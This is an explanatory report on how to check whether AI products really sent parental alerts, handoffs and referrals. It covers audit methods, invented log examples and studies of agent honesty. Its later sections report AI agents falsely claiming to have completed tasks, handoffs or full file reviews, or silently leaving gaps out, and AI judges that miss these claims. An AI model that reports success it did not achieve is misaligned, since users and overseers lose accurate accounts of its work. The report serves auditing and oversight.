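# Verifying that AI systems carried out their safeguards, escalations and handoffs

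## What counts as carrying out a safeguard, escalation or handoff

Companies increasingly promise that their AI products will take actions as well as answer questions. For example, a chatbot will alert a parent when a teenager seems suicidal, a customer-service agent will transfer a caller to a member of staff, or a symptom checker will refer a patient to a clinic. Verifying such a promise means finding out, from records or from the people concerned, whether the action took place in the cases that called for it. A checker can test what a chatbot writes by reading the conversation, but the conversation doesn't show whether an alert got through the company's review team and mail server to the parent's phone.

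### What "we notify a parent" contains

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began alerting parents in September 2025. *Introducing parental controls* (2025) set out the first version of the promise, roughly as follows. If software detects potential harm to a teenager, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they find signs of acute distress, the company will contact the parents by email, text message and push alert, unless the parents have opted out.

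By late October 2026 the wording had become more guarded. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says ChatGPT "may notify" a parent, subject to several conditions. The parent and the teenager must have linked their accounts, and alerts can take up to a few hours after that to start working. Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time. Trained reviewers must find a serious self-harm concern before a self-harm alert goes out. The alert is then sent by email, SMS or push notification, depending on the parent's contact details and settings.

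An alert leads a parent to help only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked and stay linked, the teenager writes something serious, software flags it, a reviewer agrees, OpenAI sends a message, a mail or phone company delivers it, and the parent reads it and responds. People could disagree about which step counts as "notifying a parent". A lawyer might say OpenAI has done so once it sends the message, but a mother who finds the email in her spam folder two days later would probably say that nobody notified her. The set-up steps can matter too. When outside testers posing as teenagers reported that alerts rarely came, OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026).

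### Actions the AI recommends and actions the product performs

A *safeguard* is a protective step built into an AI product or recommended by it, such as blocking an action or showing a crisis line. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes one assistant that stops using ChatGPT once it detects talk of suicide or self-harm, and shows prewritten text with crisis lines instead.

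An *escalation* passes a case to someone with more authority or skill, such as a human reviewer, a parent or the police. A bill the California Legislature considered in 2026 would freeze a chatbot after a second credible expression of crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the case and documented what to do about it. A *handoff* transfers a conversation or task from the AI to a person or another service. A *referral* directs a person to a service. The *recipient* is whoever is meant to receive any of these. One promise can contain several escalations, handoffs or referrals. For example, ChatGPT's parental alert has two escalations, first from software to reviewers and then from reviewers to a parent.

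For a checker, though, the more useful distinction is who performs the action. When a chatbot tells someone to call 988, the American suicide and crisis line, it recommends an action that the user may or may not carry out. When a product emails a parent, or an AI agent makes a *tool call* (a structured request that makes software do something, such as open a ticket), the operator's own systems perform the action and should leave a record of it. The two are easy to confuse in a conversation. "I've let your mother know" reads like a report of a performed action, but it can be a *false success*, a statement that a task is done when the system's state shows that it isn't.

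California's Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, treats these steps separately. It covers companion chatbots, meaning chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, and its main duties start in July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that admits children must provide a clear referral to a crisis service inside the conversation. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also notify a parent whose account is connected to the child's, give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or a similar line, or do both.

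The evidence differs for each duty. A transcript is enough to show whether the referral appeared. A notice to a parent needs a sending record, and the direct connection needs proof that the button existed and worked when the child needed it. An operator that relies on the button may comply without any parent learning of the matter at that point. The law also excuses the notice where it would risk serious harm to the child, so an operator may have had good reason not to send one, but only a record of that decision can show that it wasn't an oversight.

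### The chain of stages

Most promises of this kind run through the same eight stages, whoever the recipient is.

| Stage | Record that could show it | Who writes the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A case warrants action | A trained reader's judgement of the conversation against written criteria | Nobody, until someone arranges the reading |
| 2. The system detects it | A flag or risk score, with the time | The operator |
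| 3. Someone or something decides | The reviewer's decision and reason, or the rule that the software applied | The operator |
| 4. The message goes out | The log of outgoing messages or tool calls | The operator or its messaging supplier |
| 5. The message arrives | A delivery receipt or a bounce notice | The mail provider, phone carrier or push service |
| 6. The recipient opens it | A read receipt, a click, the recipient's own account | The recipient's device, or the recipient |
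| 7. The recipient acts | A call log, a case note, a crisis line's contact record | The recipient or the service they contacted |
| 8. The person's situation changes | A health record, a follow-up interview | A clinic, or the person |

The operator writes nearly all the records of the stages from detection to sending. From delivery onward, more of the evidence consists of *independent records*, which come from parties that neither the AI system nor its operator controls. This makes them more credible, but they are usually harder to get. They also prove less than they may seem to. For example, a delivery receipt is weak evidence that anyone could have noticed the alert, because a mail server may accept a message and still file it as spam.

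Records are unevenly distributed in a second OpenAI feature, Trusted Contact, which lets an adult nominate one person whom ChatGPT may alert about a suicide risk. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the nominee must accept an invitation within a week. If monitoring software later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained people review the conversation. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message.

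The early stages leave plenty of evidence. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* says that the company may hold the status of each invitation (accepted, declined, expired, withdrawn or removed). It also says that a user who sees no on-screen warning can assume the conversation will not go to human review. A screenshot of that warning is therefore evidence of detection held by the user rather than the company.

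OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* asks the contact to check in with the user and listen, and to try another route or another trusted person if the first attempt fails. OpenAI describes no step in which the contact reports back, so evidence that the two spoke could come only from them, or perhaps from their phones.

A company can fairly object to being blamed for every case that ends in the last stages, since it may never have promised those stages and cannot make a parent open an email. It has less reason to object to measuring those cases, because it chose the channel, the wording and the delay, and all three probably affect whether the recipient responds.

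### Passive referral and warm handoff

Suppose a transcript shows that a chatbot gave a distressed user the number of a crisis line. The transcript is good evidence that those words appeared in the conversation, but not that the user called, that anyone answered, or that the call helped. The number may also have been wrong. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often could not give accurate information about them.

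The little evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's referral is discouraging. In qualitative research with adults who had turned to chatbots during a crisis, which Zuromski and colleagues also cite, none reported using a crisis line the chatbot had referred them to, and some found the referral itself distressing. Qualitative research can't show how often this happens, and this research covered only adults. Nobody has studied whether young people use the services that chatbots recommend, and companies keep their data on who clicks through private. (Zuromski and colleagues work at Crisis Text Line, a text-based crisis service, so they know the services that receive referrals well and also have a stake in them.) Studies of chatbots built specifically for mental health don't fill the gap. Across 21 of them, Olisaeloka and colleagues found mostly underdeveloped crisis referral protocols and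 little systematic monitoring of adverse events.

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) counts crisis referrals by the notices shown to users. From July 2027, operators of companion chatbots must report each year how many times they issued a crisis referral notification, so ten notices to one user count as ten. They do not have to report how many users were at risk or how many reached a crisis line, so a rising total could mean more people in trouble or just a more sensitive trigger.

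All of this concerns *passive referral*, in which the person must make contact themselves. In a *warm handoff*, the system connects them directly. *Voices from the Field* (Scaffidi, Reuland and colleagues, 2026) gives the most exact description of one, for telephone transfers between 988 and 911, the American emergency number. It lists the elements that a group of practitioners and researchers agreed on. The person transferring the call tells the caller about the transfer and seeks consent where possible. Announcing the transfer and treating the caller's silence as consent is not enough. They stay on the line and explain the situation so that the caller needn't repeat it, passing on only what is relevant. They leave once the other party has answered or, if a mobile team is on its way, once the team has arrived.

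Some chatbots now let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat. That takes less effort than dialling, but the user still has to start the contact, so it remains a passive referral as defined here.

A warm handoff can produce a record of the transfer on one side and a record of the answer on the other, and a checker can compare them. After a passive referral, the crisis line usually has nothing to connect the call to a chatbot. The warm handoff is therefore easier to verify, but not necessarily better for the person. Zuromski and colleagues treat whether it is better as an open research question for chatbots, along with what happens when no human counsellor is free.

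### The completion rate and its denominator

The following figures are invented. In one month, 1,000 chatbot conversations warrant an alert to a parent, and the number of cases then falls as follows.

| Stage reached | Conversations | Share of the previous stage | Share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted an alert | 1,000 | – | 100% |
| Detected | 800 | 80% | 80% |
| Alert sent | 600 | 75% | 60% |
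| Delivered | 540 | 90% | 54% |
| Opened in time | 400 | 74% | 40% |
| Acted on | 300 | 75% | 30% |

The company could truthfully report that it delivers 90% of its alerts (540 of 600), even though parents acted in 30% of the cases that needed them (300 of 1,000).

The *completion rate* is the share of cases needing an action in which the action reached a stated stage within a stated time. Its denominator is always the number of cases that needed the action, here 1,000, so the completion rate is 54% for delivery and 30% for parental action. Other denominators give higher percentages because they leave out the cases that failed earlier. The same 300 parental actions are 37.5% of detected cases, 50% of alerts sent, 56% of alerts delivered and 75% of alerts opened in time. These figures are also correct, and an engineer looking for a fault would want several of them.

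The choice also affects what a company tries to repair. A team that tracked only its delivery rate would work on delivery, the step that loses the fewest conversations in this example, at 60. If every alert arrived and nothing else changed, parents would act in about 333 cases. If the software detected every case instead, they would act in 375.

Time limits and units also need to be defined. Whether an alert was "opened in time" depends on the limit and on when the clock starts. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI aims to complete the human review in under an hour, but that target doesn't cover how long detection takes beforehand or how long the message then sits unread. Units matter because if each of the 600 alerts goes out by email, text and push, the company's log holds 1,800 messages, and the percentage of messages delivered can differ considerably from the percentage of parents reached.

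False alarms make the middle of the chain harder to check. Say the software also flagged 400 conversations that needed no alert, and reviewers correctly rejected all of them. The log now shows 1,200 flagged conversations and 600 alerts. Of the 600 rejections, 400 were correct and 200 were mistakes, but someone has to reread the rejected cases to find that out because the totals don't separate the two.

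The 1,000 is the hardest figure to get, because trained readers have to look for the 200 conversations the software missed among all the unflagged ones. If the chatbot had a million conversations that month, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged ones would contain about two of the misses.

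## Stating the claim so that records can settle it

Nobody can count the alerts a company missed without first settling which conversations called for one, and a promise such as "we notify parents" doesn't settle it. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, sets out a method for turning statements like this into claims that a third party can check. Whoever makes or checks the claim has to fix four things before looking at any evidence:

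1. The policy, meaning the rule that the actions must meet, and its version. OpenAI's promise about parental alerts has changed since 2025, so a parent complaining of a missed alert needs to know which wording applied that day.
2. The actions and the period that the claim covers.
3. The records that will settle it and who writes each of them. The checker must be able to obtain these records, and how far to trust one depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.
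4. The decision rule, which says what findings lead to what verdict.

Records can't settle the claim "Our agent is safe" because it gives a checker no record to ask for. Before companies publish claims, Zhao advises them to write the claims out so that records can settle them. Zhao also advises auditors to agree on the decision rule with the company before they open the records.

### Three verdicts

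A claim that every action of some kind met a policy is *contradicted* if the records establish that at least one genuine action of that kind broke the policy. It is *supported* if every recorded action of that kind complied and there is evidence that the records captured all of them. Otherwise the verdict is *undecidable*, and the checker names the missing record.

Violations involving alerts and approvals are often failures to act. The absence of a log entry proves such a failure only if the log is complete for that period. Otherwise, the company may have sent the alert and lost the entry.

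*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) had earlier defined three verdicts for single actions. An action complies with a rule, violates it, or is undecidable because the log lacks a field that the rule depends on. For example, nobody can check a rule about approvals using a log with no field for them, however many entries the log has. The framework covers only rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool needs prior user approval". It defers rules that depend on what a message means, such as a rule against disclosing something that could identify a customer, to later work. Zhao leaves them out too. This restriction matters here because judging whether a teenager's message shows a serious risk of suicide also depends on what the message means.

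### One claim about emails, with five states of the evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with records invented for teaching. In the example, a firm's AI agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails them out. The firm says that "a person approves every external email".

The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, each such email needs a *grant*, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and identify the attachment by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The relevant logs are the agent's own, the authorization server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway that every external email has to pass through.

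This claim is narrower than the firm's statement. It leaves out emails without attachments and lets a person approve a batch of documents for one recipient in a single step. A client who relied on the original wording might feel misled, but the difference is now visible.

In State A, the checker has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and allow the agent to email any address. The checker can't settle the claim, because the settings don't record what the agent sent.

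State B adds the three logs for one email. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, the agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged its delivery at 10:02:15. All three entries have the same recipient and attachment, so that email met P-7. Confirming the claim about March still requires the same match for every other email.

State C concerns an email to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's log, which was complete for the period, has no grant covering it. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. The user may well have clicked "confirm" and meant it, but the policy required a grant, and the only evidence of the click is an entry by the agent's own software.

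In State D, the agent's entry for another email lacks both a grant and the identifier that would link it to other records, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. This makes the email undecidable. Zhao says that reporting a violation here would be an error, because a grant may have existed even though the surviving records don't show one. The checker should report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure.

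In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, which ties each entry to the one before. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The sender of the fourth email remains undecidable without another record that identifies it, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program.

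All three logs in this case come from inside the firm. Its identity team exports the grants and its IT department exports the deliveries, so the evidence is separate from the agent and the team that runs it, which is what Zhao means by independence. A client who distrusts the whole firm would need more than these logs, because the operator controls all three writers and none of the logs is independent in the stricter sense used earlier.

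### Why one exception is enough and a clean log isn't

Suppose the agent sends two emails in March, both with grants, and logs them. Now suppose it also sends a third without a grant and leaves that one out of its log. The log is identical in both cases, so a checker who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. The verdict can't be "supported", because that would be wrong in the second case, or "contradicted", because that would be wrong in the first, so it has to be "undecidable".

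When the gateway's log is added, the checker can see the third email in the second version. A complete log of grants shows that nobody approved that email, so the checker can report "contradicted" without reading anything about the other two, because one unapproved email is enough to disprove a claim about every email.

Records support the claim only if they show no violation and would have shown one had it occurred. Signatures and hash chains can't ensure this, because they remain valid when the agent sends an email without logging it. Zhao proves that support is impossible without records that would show a violation, but doesn't claim that they are enough. A gateway log helps only if every email has to pass through the gateway.

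The proofs make the following assumptions about the records. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave actions out of its records but never invents any. The other writers are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party can't alter or forge their records. When one of these other writers logs an approval under a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder. A log described as complete holds every event of its kind for the period.

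If an independent writer is inaccurate, either verdict can be wrong. If a gateway fails to log some deliveries, an unapproved email could go unnoticed, and the checker would wrongly support the claim. If a server loses a grant but its log is believed to be complete, an approved email would look unapproved, and the checker would wrongly contradict the claim. The single exception is therefore only as reliable as evidence against the claim as the log from which the approval is missing.

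Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, builds on Zhao's result and separates a record's form, which software can check, from its truth, which it can't. A false record in the right format therefore passes every check. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability, in which some described colleagues falsifying records or adjusting their timing. A checker can at least test whatever writes the log, for example by sending twenty messages at known times and checking that the log shows all twenty at those times.

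The method assumes that the audited party never invents an action. This assumption suits emails better than alerts, because a firm gains nothing by logging an unapproved email it never sent, but a company that has promised alerts can hide a failure by logging an alert it never sent. A checker who applies the method to alerts should therefore treat every alert in the company's log as unproven until a phone carrier or mail provider confirms it.

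Zhao acknowledges not having tested the method, and the email case includes no measurements. To test it properly, researchers would plant known violations in a complete set of records, then delete fields or whole records, or trim a log and sign it again. They would measure how often checkers reached the right verdict, correctly answered "undecidable" or wrongly announced a contradiction, and how long each check took. The proofs follow from the model and don't depend on such a test, but it isn't known whether two competent people given the same promise and records would agree on the verdict. The method also doesn't cover privacy or chains of agents that delegate to one another.

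### What comes from financial auditing

Zhao adapts long-standing auditing rules about what must be in place before a check begins. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020) is the British version of the international standard for *assurance engagements*, in which a practitioner checks a statement against criteria and reports a conclusion. Before accepting the work, the practitioner must decide whether the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The report's users must have access to the criteria, and the practitioner must expect to be able to obtain the evidence. If these conditions are not met and nobody can fix them, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it.

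The parties agree on the terms in writing. The practitioner may not accept a later change to them without reasonable justification and, even if the change is justified, may not disregard evidence obtained before it. This rule would be useful for AI products. A company that sees poor results for newly created accounts may want to exclude those accounts, perhaps for good reasons, but the results already obtained should stay in the report.

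In Zhao's version, the policy serves as the criteria and the records serve as the evidence. Zhao leaves aside how large an error must be to matter, how to draw a sample, and whether the auditor is independent of the client, all of which a professional auditor would have to deal with. The three verdicts are therefore not assurance opinions, and a company shouldn't present them as such.

Auditors also distinguish between *occurrence*, meaning that the recorded events happened, and *completeness*, meaning that every event that should have been recorded was. The accountancy body ACCA explains in an article for exam candidates that auditors test the two in opposite directions. To test whether recorded sales occurred, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and traces them back to invoices, dispatch notes and customers' orders. To test completeness, the auditor starts with customers' orders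 and looks for each one in the ledger.

To test occurrence for parental alerts, a checker takes alerts from the company's log and looks for them in the phone carrier's records. In the invented month described earlier, all 600 alerts could pass this test, and the checker would still not have found the 400 conversations that warranted an alert and got none. To find those, the checker has to start from conversations that warranted an alert and look for the alert.

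The starting list has to come from somewhere other than the company's list of alerts, and for chatbots this is a serious problem. A shop's customers keep their own copies of their orders, but a conversation about suicide may exist only on the company's servers and in the account of a teenager who doesn't want to show it to anyone.

### Rewriting "parents are notified within an hour"

The company making the promise in this example is invented, because OpenAI does not give parents a deadline for its alerts. Several of the promise's conditions resemble OpenAI's.

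Suppose a teenager first writes about a suicide plan at 20:02. Software flags the conversation at 20:31, and a reviewer confirms a serious concern at 21:24. The company sends a text message at 21:26, the carrier delivers it at 21:27, and the mother reads it at 22:40. The table shows how long the notification took under nine readings of the promise.

| Clock starts when | Until sent | Until delivered | Until read |
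|---|---|---|---|
| The teenager writes the message (20:02) | 84 min | 85 min | 158 min |
| Software flags it (20:31) | 55 min | 56 min | 129 min |
| The reviewer confirms it (21:24) | 2 min | 3 min | 76 min |

The promise is kept under four of the nine readings and broken under the other five. The company could truthfully report 2 minutes, and the mother more than two and a half hours.

Exclusions cause just as much trouble, as in the dispute over outside tests of ChatGPT's parental alerts. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that more than a dozen new teenage accounts produced no alerts within an hour. OpenAI told the testers, from the watchdog Common Sense Media, that accounts must first be linked for about three hours, a more exact figure than the "few hours" on its help page. The testers replied that they had used accounts linked for both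 shorter and longer periods, and stood by their findings. If both sides had agreed on three hours beforehand, they could have settled which test accounts counted, even if they still disagreed about the results.

Other exclusions are harder for a parent to guess. OpenAI sends alerts about disordered eating only for conversations in ChatGPT's Chat section, not in Work or Codex. A parent who knows only that such alerts exist would probably expect them wherever the conversation happens.

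The trigger determines which failures the claim can reveal. If the trigger is a conversation that warrants an alert, the claim covers cases the software missed, but somebody has to read and judge the conversations. If it is a reviewer's decision, the check is much easier, but the claim leaves out every case that no reviewer saw. The same choice arises in legislation. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a press release on Adam's Law, says that the duty to notify a parent can arise when the operator is aware that a child has self-harmed. That part of the duty therefore applies less often to an operator that detects fewer cases.

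The worksheet below for the invented company uses the software's flag as the trigger. Using the reviewer's confirmation instead would leave a loophole, because a case could wait in the queue for a week without counting.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "Parents are notified within an hour." |
| Policy and version | Alert policy, version 2: within 60 minutes of a flag, either an alert reaches the linked parent or a reviewer records why none is needed |
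| Trigger | The software flags a teenager's conversation for self-harm |
| Start of the clock | The time of the first flag in the conversation |
| End of the clock | The earliest delivery by text or email, or the time of the reviewer's recorded rejection |
| Cases and period | Every conversation flagged from 1 to 31 March, in all of the company's products |
| Exclusions | Accounts that were unlinked, or had been linked for under three hours, at the time of the flag; parents who had already switched alerts off |
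| Records and writers | Flag log (an outside firm that runs the detection software); review log and account-linking history (the company); delivery records (the phone carrier and mail provider, sent straight to the checker) |
| Contradicted if | Complete records show a flagged conversation with no delivery and no recorded rejection within 60 minutes |
| Supported if | The flag log captured every flag, and each one has a delivery or a recorded rejection in time |
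| Undecidable if | Neither of these holds; the checker names the missing record |
| Left to other claims | Whether the software missed cases; whether the rejections were right; whether the parent read the alert |

The outside firm runs the detection software because a company that wrote its own flag log could leave out a flag that nobody acted on, and no other record would show the gap. A checker using that log might still contradict the claim by finding an exception, but could never support it. Few companies are likely to have an outside firm in this role, so most should expect "undecidable" as their best result on a promise of this kind.

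The exclusions also need checking, because each one removes cases from the list and the company itself keeps the linking history. Parents may have evidence to check it against. OpenAI, for example, notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks the accounts, so a parent who received no notice has grounds to question an entry listing the account as unlinked.

The checker then applies the rule to March. The outside firm's log lists 643 flagged conversations after exclusions. In 240, a reviewer rejected the flag within the hour and gave a reason, and in 385 an alert arrived in time. For nine conversations, complete records show that no alert arrived by text or email within the hour and that nobody had rejected the flag. For another six, the carrier has already deleted its delivery records. The last three have no entry in the company's review log, which was not working for part of the month.

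The nine late alerts contradict the claim as written. Without them it would be undecidable, because of the other nine conversations with missing records.

The company might reply that it never meant every case. That is reasonable for a service that depends on human reviewers and phone networks, but it is a different claim and needs a different decision rule from Zhao's verdicts on "every action". A simple rule takes the number of known failures as the minimum and adds the unresolved cases to get the maximum. Here the true number of failures is between 9 and 18 out of 643.

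| Share of cases promised within an hour | Failures allowed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6 | Contradicted |
| 98% | 12 | Undecidable |
| 95% | 32 | Supported |

The same records give all three verdicts, so a company that sets its target after seeing the results can choose the verdict.

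## Checking an AI agent's report against what happened in the system

When an AI agent passes a case to a person, it usually tells the customer, "I've passed this to a colleague." The customer rarely has any other evidence of the handoff, and the company may not look for any. Because an agent can write that sentence when no colleague has received anything, a checker has to look for the case in the system where it should have arrived.

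### How the sentence and the action come apart

An AI agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and the software around it. The software shows some of this text to the customer and treats the rest as tool calls, which it carries out before returning the results to the model. Unless the developers add a check, the model can write "I've passed this to a colleague" whatever those results were.

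Sometimes the agent makes no tool call and just writes the sentence that normally ends such a conversation. Sometimes it makes a call that fails, perhaps because a login has expired, and reports success anyway. The hardest case to spot is a call that works but changes nothing useful. The agent may have looked up the customer's old ticket instead of opening a new one, or opened the new one in a queue that nobody reads.

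Suppose a customer tells a telecoms company's agent at 14:00 that her father's emergency alarm has lost its connection. At 14:06 the agent replies, "I've passed this to a colleague, who will call you today." A checker can test this in four steps:

1. Extract the claimed action and write it as something a record could show. Here, the agent opened a ticket about the alarm, for this customer, between 14:00 and 14:06, in a queue that staff work through. The phone call is a separate claim, which the checker can't test until the day is over.
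2. Find the tool call in the agent's log. It must be a call that opens a ticket, with the right customer and a time before the sentence. A call that only searches for tickets doesn't count.
3. Read the result. A ticket number is good evidence and an error message is bad news, but "request accepted" may only mean that the help desk will try later.
4. Query the help desk itself, using a login that the agent doesn't control. The ticket should exist, describe the right problem and sit in the right queue. Staff may later merge or close it, so the checker needs the ticket's history as well as its current state.

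Suppose the company checks 500 such statements (the figures here are invented). For 40 of them the log has no matching call, for 20 the call returned an error, and for 440 it returned a success message. The help desk has a proper ticket for 425 of those 440. It also has one for 4 of the 20 calls that returned an error, because the connection dropped just after the help desk opened the ticket. In all, 429 statements are true and 71 are false.

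| The checker stops after | Statements judged false | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the tool call | 40 (8%) | Misses 31 false statements |
| Reading the result | 60 (12%) | Misses 15 false statements and rejects 4 true ones |
| Querying the help desk | 71 (14.2%) | None, if the help desk's records are right |

The company controls all these records, so an outsider might still want a signed receipt from the recipient. The procedure also checks only whether reported handoffs happened, so it can't find one that the agent should have made but never mentioned.

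### How often agents report success after failing

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured false success in 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The runs came from a public leaderboard and covered eight model families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. Each task specifies the correct end state of the system, for example with a flight changed or a refund issued. A program compares the actual end state with this specification, and the run fails if they differ, whatever the agent told the customer.

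The agents failed 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these by checking each closing message against two lists of phrases. There were 616 false successes, with claims such as "your refund has been processed", and 753 honest failures, with admissions such as "I'm unable to". The other 361 runs were ambiguous because their messages matched both lists or neither.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes (approx.) | Share of failures | Share of all runs |
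|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 177 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 424 | 47% | 11% |
| Telecoms | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 6% |

The paper's introduction gives a slightly wider range for airline and retail, 44 to 52%. These are shares of failed runs. In each domain, false successes make up about a tenth of all runs. A company might care more about how often an agent's report of success is false. If every successful run also ended with a report of success, about 7% of those reports were false (616 of 8,762).

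The telecoms figure is the most interesting because the simulated customer in those tasks can check the state too, whereas in the other two domains only the agent can change the database. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check, or the customer's replies may alert them to the failure. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because there was only one such domain and it may differ from the others in other ways. If the hypothesis is right, it is worrying for safeguards, because a teenager has no way to check a chatbot's claim that it has alerted a crisis team.

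Advani counted the phrase "transferring you to a human agent" as a sign of honest failure, but nobody checked whether the transfer took place. The 616 may therefore leave out false claims of a handoff. They may also include some agents that did what they claimed but got another part of the task wrong. Advani read 200 of the sorted failures by hand and found that 91.5% were labeled correctly, which suggests that the phrase lists worked well for the categories as defined.

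The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In that reasoning, the model tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

A second test doesn't depend on interpreting phrases. In AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, then write "success" or "fail" in a database field. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit entry (75.8%), the agent had written "success". Advani left out agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. In a typical false success, the agent read data from the apps but didn't change anything. The models were much older, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

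### Why AI judges missed it

Companies often have another AI model read the transcript and decide whether the agent did its job. Advani tested five of these judges on a sample of 295 runs, using several prompts. Each judge's score was the chance that it rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 0.64.

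The judges tended to believe the agent and rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, regardless of what had happened in the database. When one agent falsely claimed success and another admitted failure, the judges usually gave the honest agent the lower mark, although both had failed.

Wording can't be the whole explanation, though. When Advani removed the closing message, Sonnet's score rose only from 0.58 to 0.64. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which even the agent hadn't seen. The judges apparently also had trouble telling from the tool results whether the right change had taken place.

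Advani reports a similar failure in AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54. This is weaker evidence because every run in that comparison had failed, so a judge that could perfectly tell whether a task was completed would have marked them all as failures and scored about 0.5.

A far simpler program learns from labelled examples which words and word pairs go with false success. It scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best AI judge.

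Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations, of which 700 are false successes, and its staff have time to check 1,000. They would find about 70 false successes by picking conversations at random, around 90 by using the AI judge, and around 500 by using the word-based program. The judge's figure is only a rough guide, because Advani tested the judge on a sample with a much higher proportion of false successes.

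The simple program did much worse on retail conversations when it was trained on airline ones, and vice versa, until Advani added 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, the program's classification changed in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. Half of its flags were false alarms. It is useful for choosing which conversations to look up in the help desk, but it can't replace looking them up.

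### Claims to have checked everything

Some reports cover many actions. An agent might write, "I've read all 60 flagged conversations and escalated the serious ones." Finding a few tickets at the help desk wouldn't show whether the agent had read the other conversations.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested claims of this sort in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each model did each of the five tasks 20 times, except that Gemini refused three of the tasks. The tasks were feasible, and all the files fitted into each model's working memory.

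The researchers used the tool results to work out which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

In 409 of those 774 incomplete reviews (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. It did not mention the gap in another 213 (27.5%) and admitted it in the remaining 152. Smyth and colleagues call both the false claims and the omissions "misleading". Together, they make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews and 55% of all runs.

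| Model | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a full review | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 95% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 85% |
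| Four open-weight models together | 244 of 400 | 61% | 75% |

The last two columns are shares of the incomplete reviews. A checker should count omissions as well as false claims. For example, Grok rarely made an outright false claim, but it did not mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete reviews.

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the files.

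These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly against Claude Opus. All the tasks involved reading files. No agent had to alert or transfer anyone, and an agent may notice a missing alert more easily than an unread file.

The method is still worth copying. An AI judge classified the reports here too, but it had a computed list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched. It only had to compare the report with that list, which is much easier than deciding from a transcript whether a task succeeded. For the 60 conversations, a company could log which ones the agent opened and compare the log with the report.

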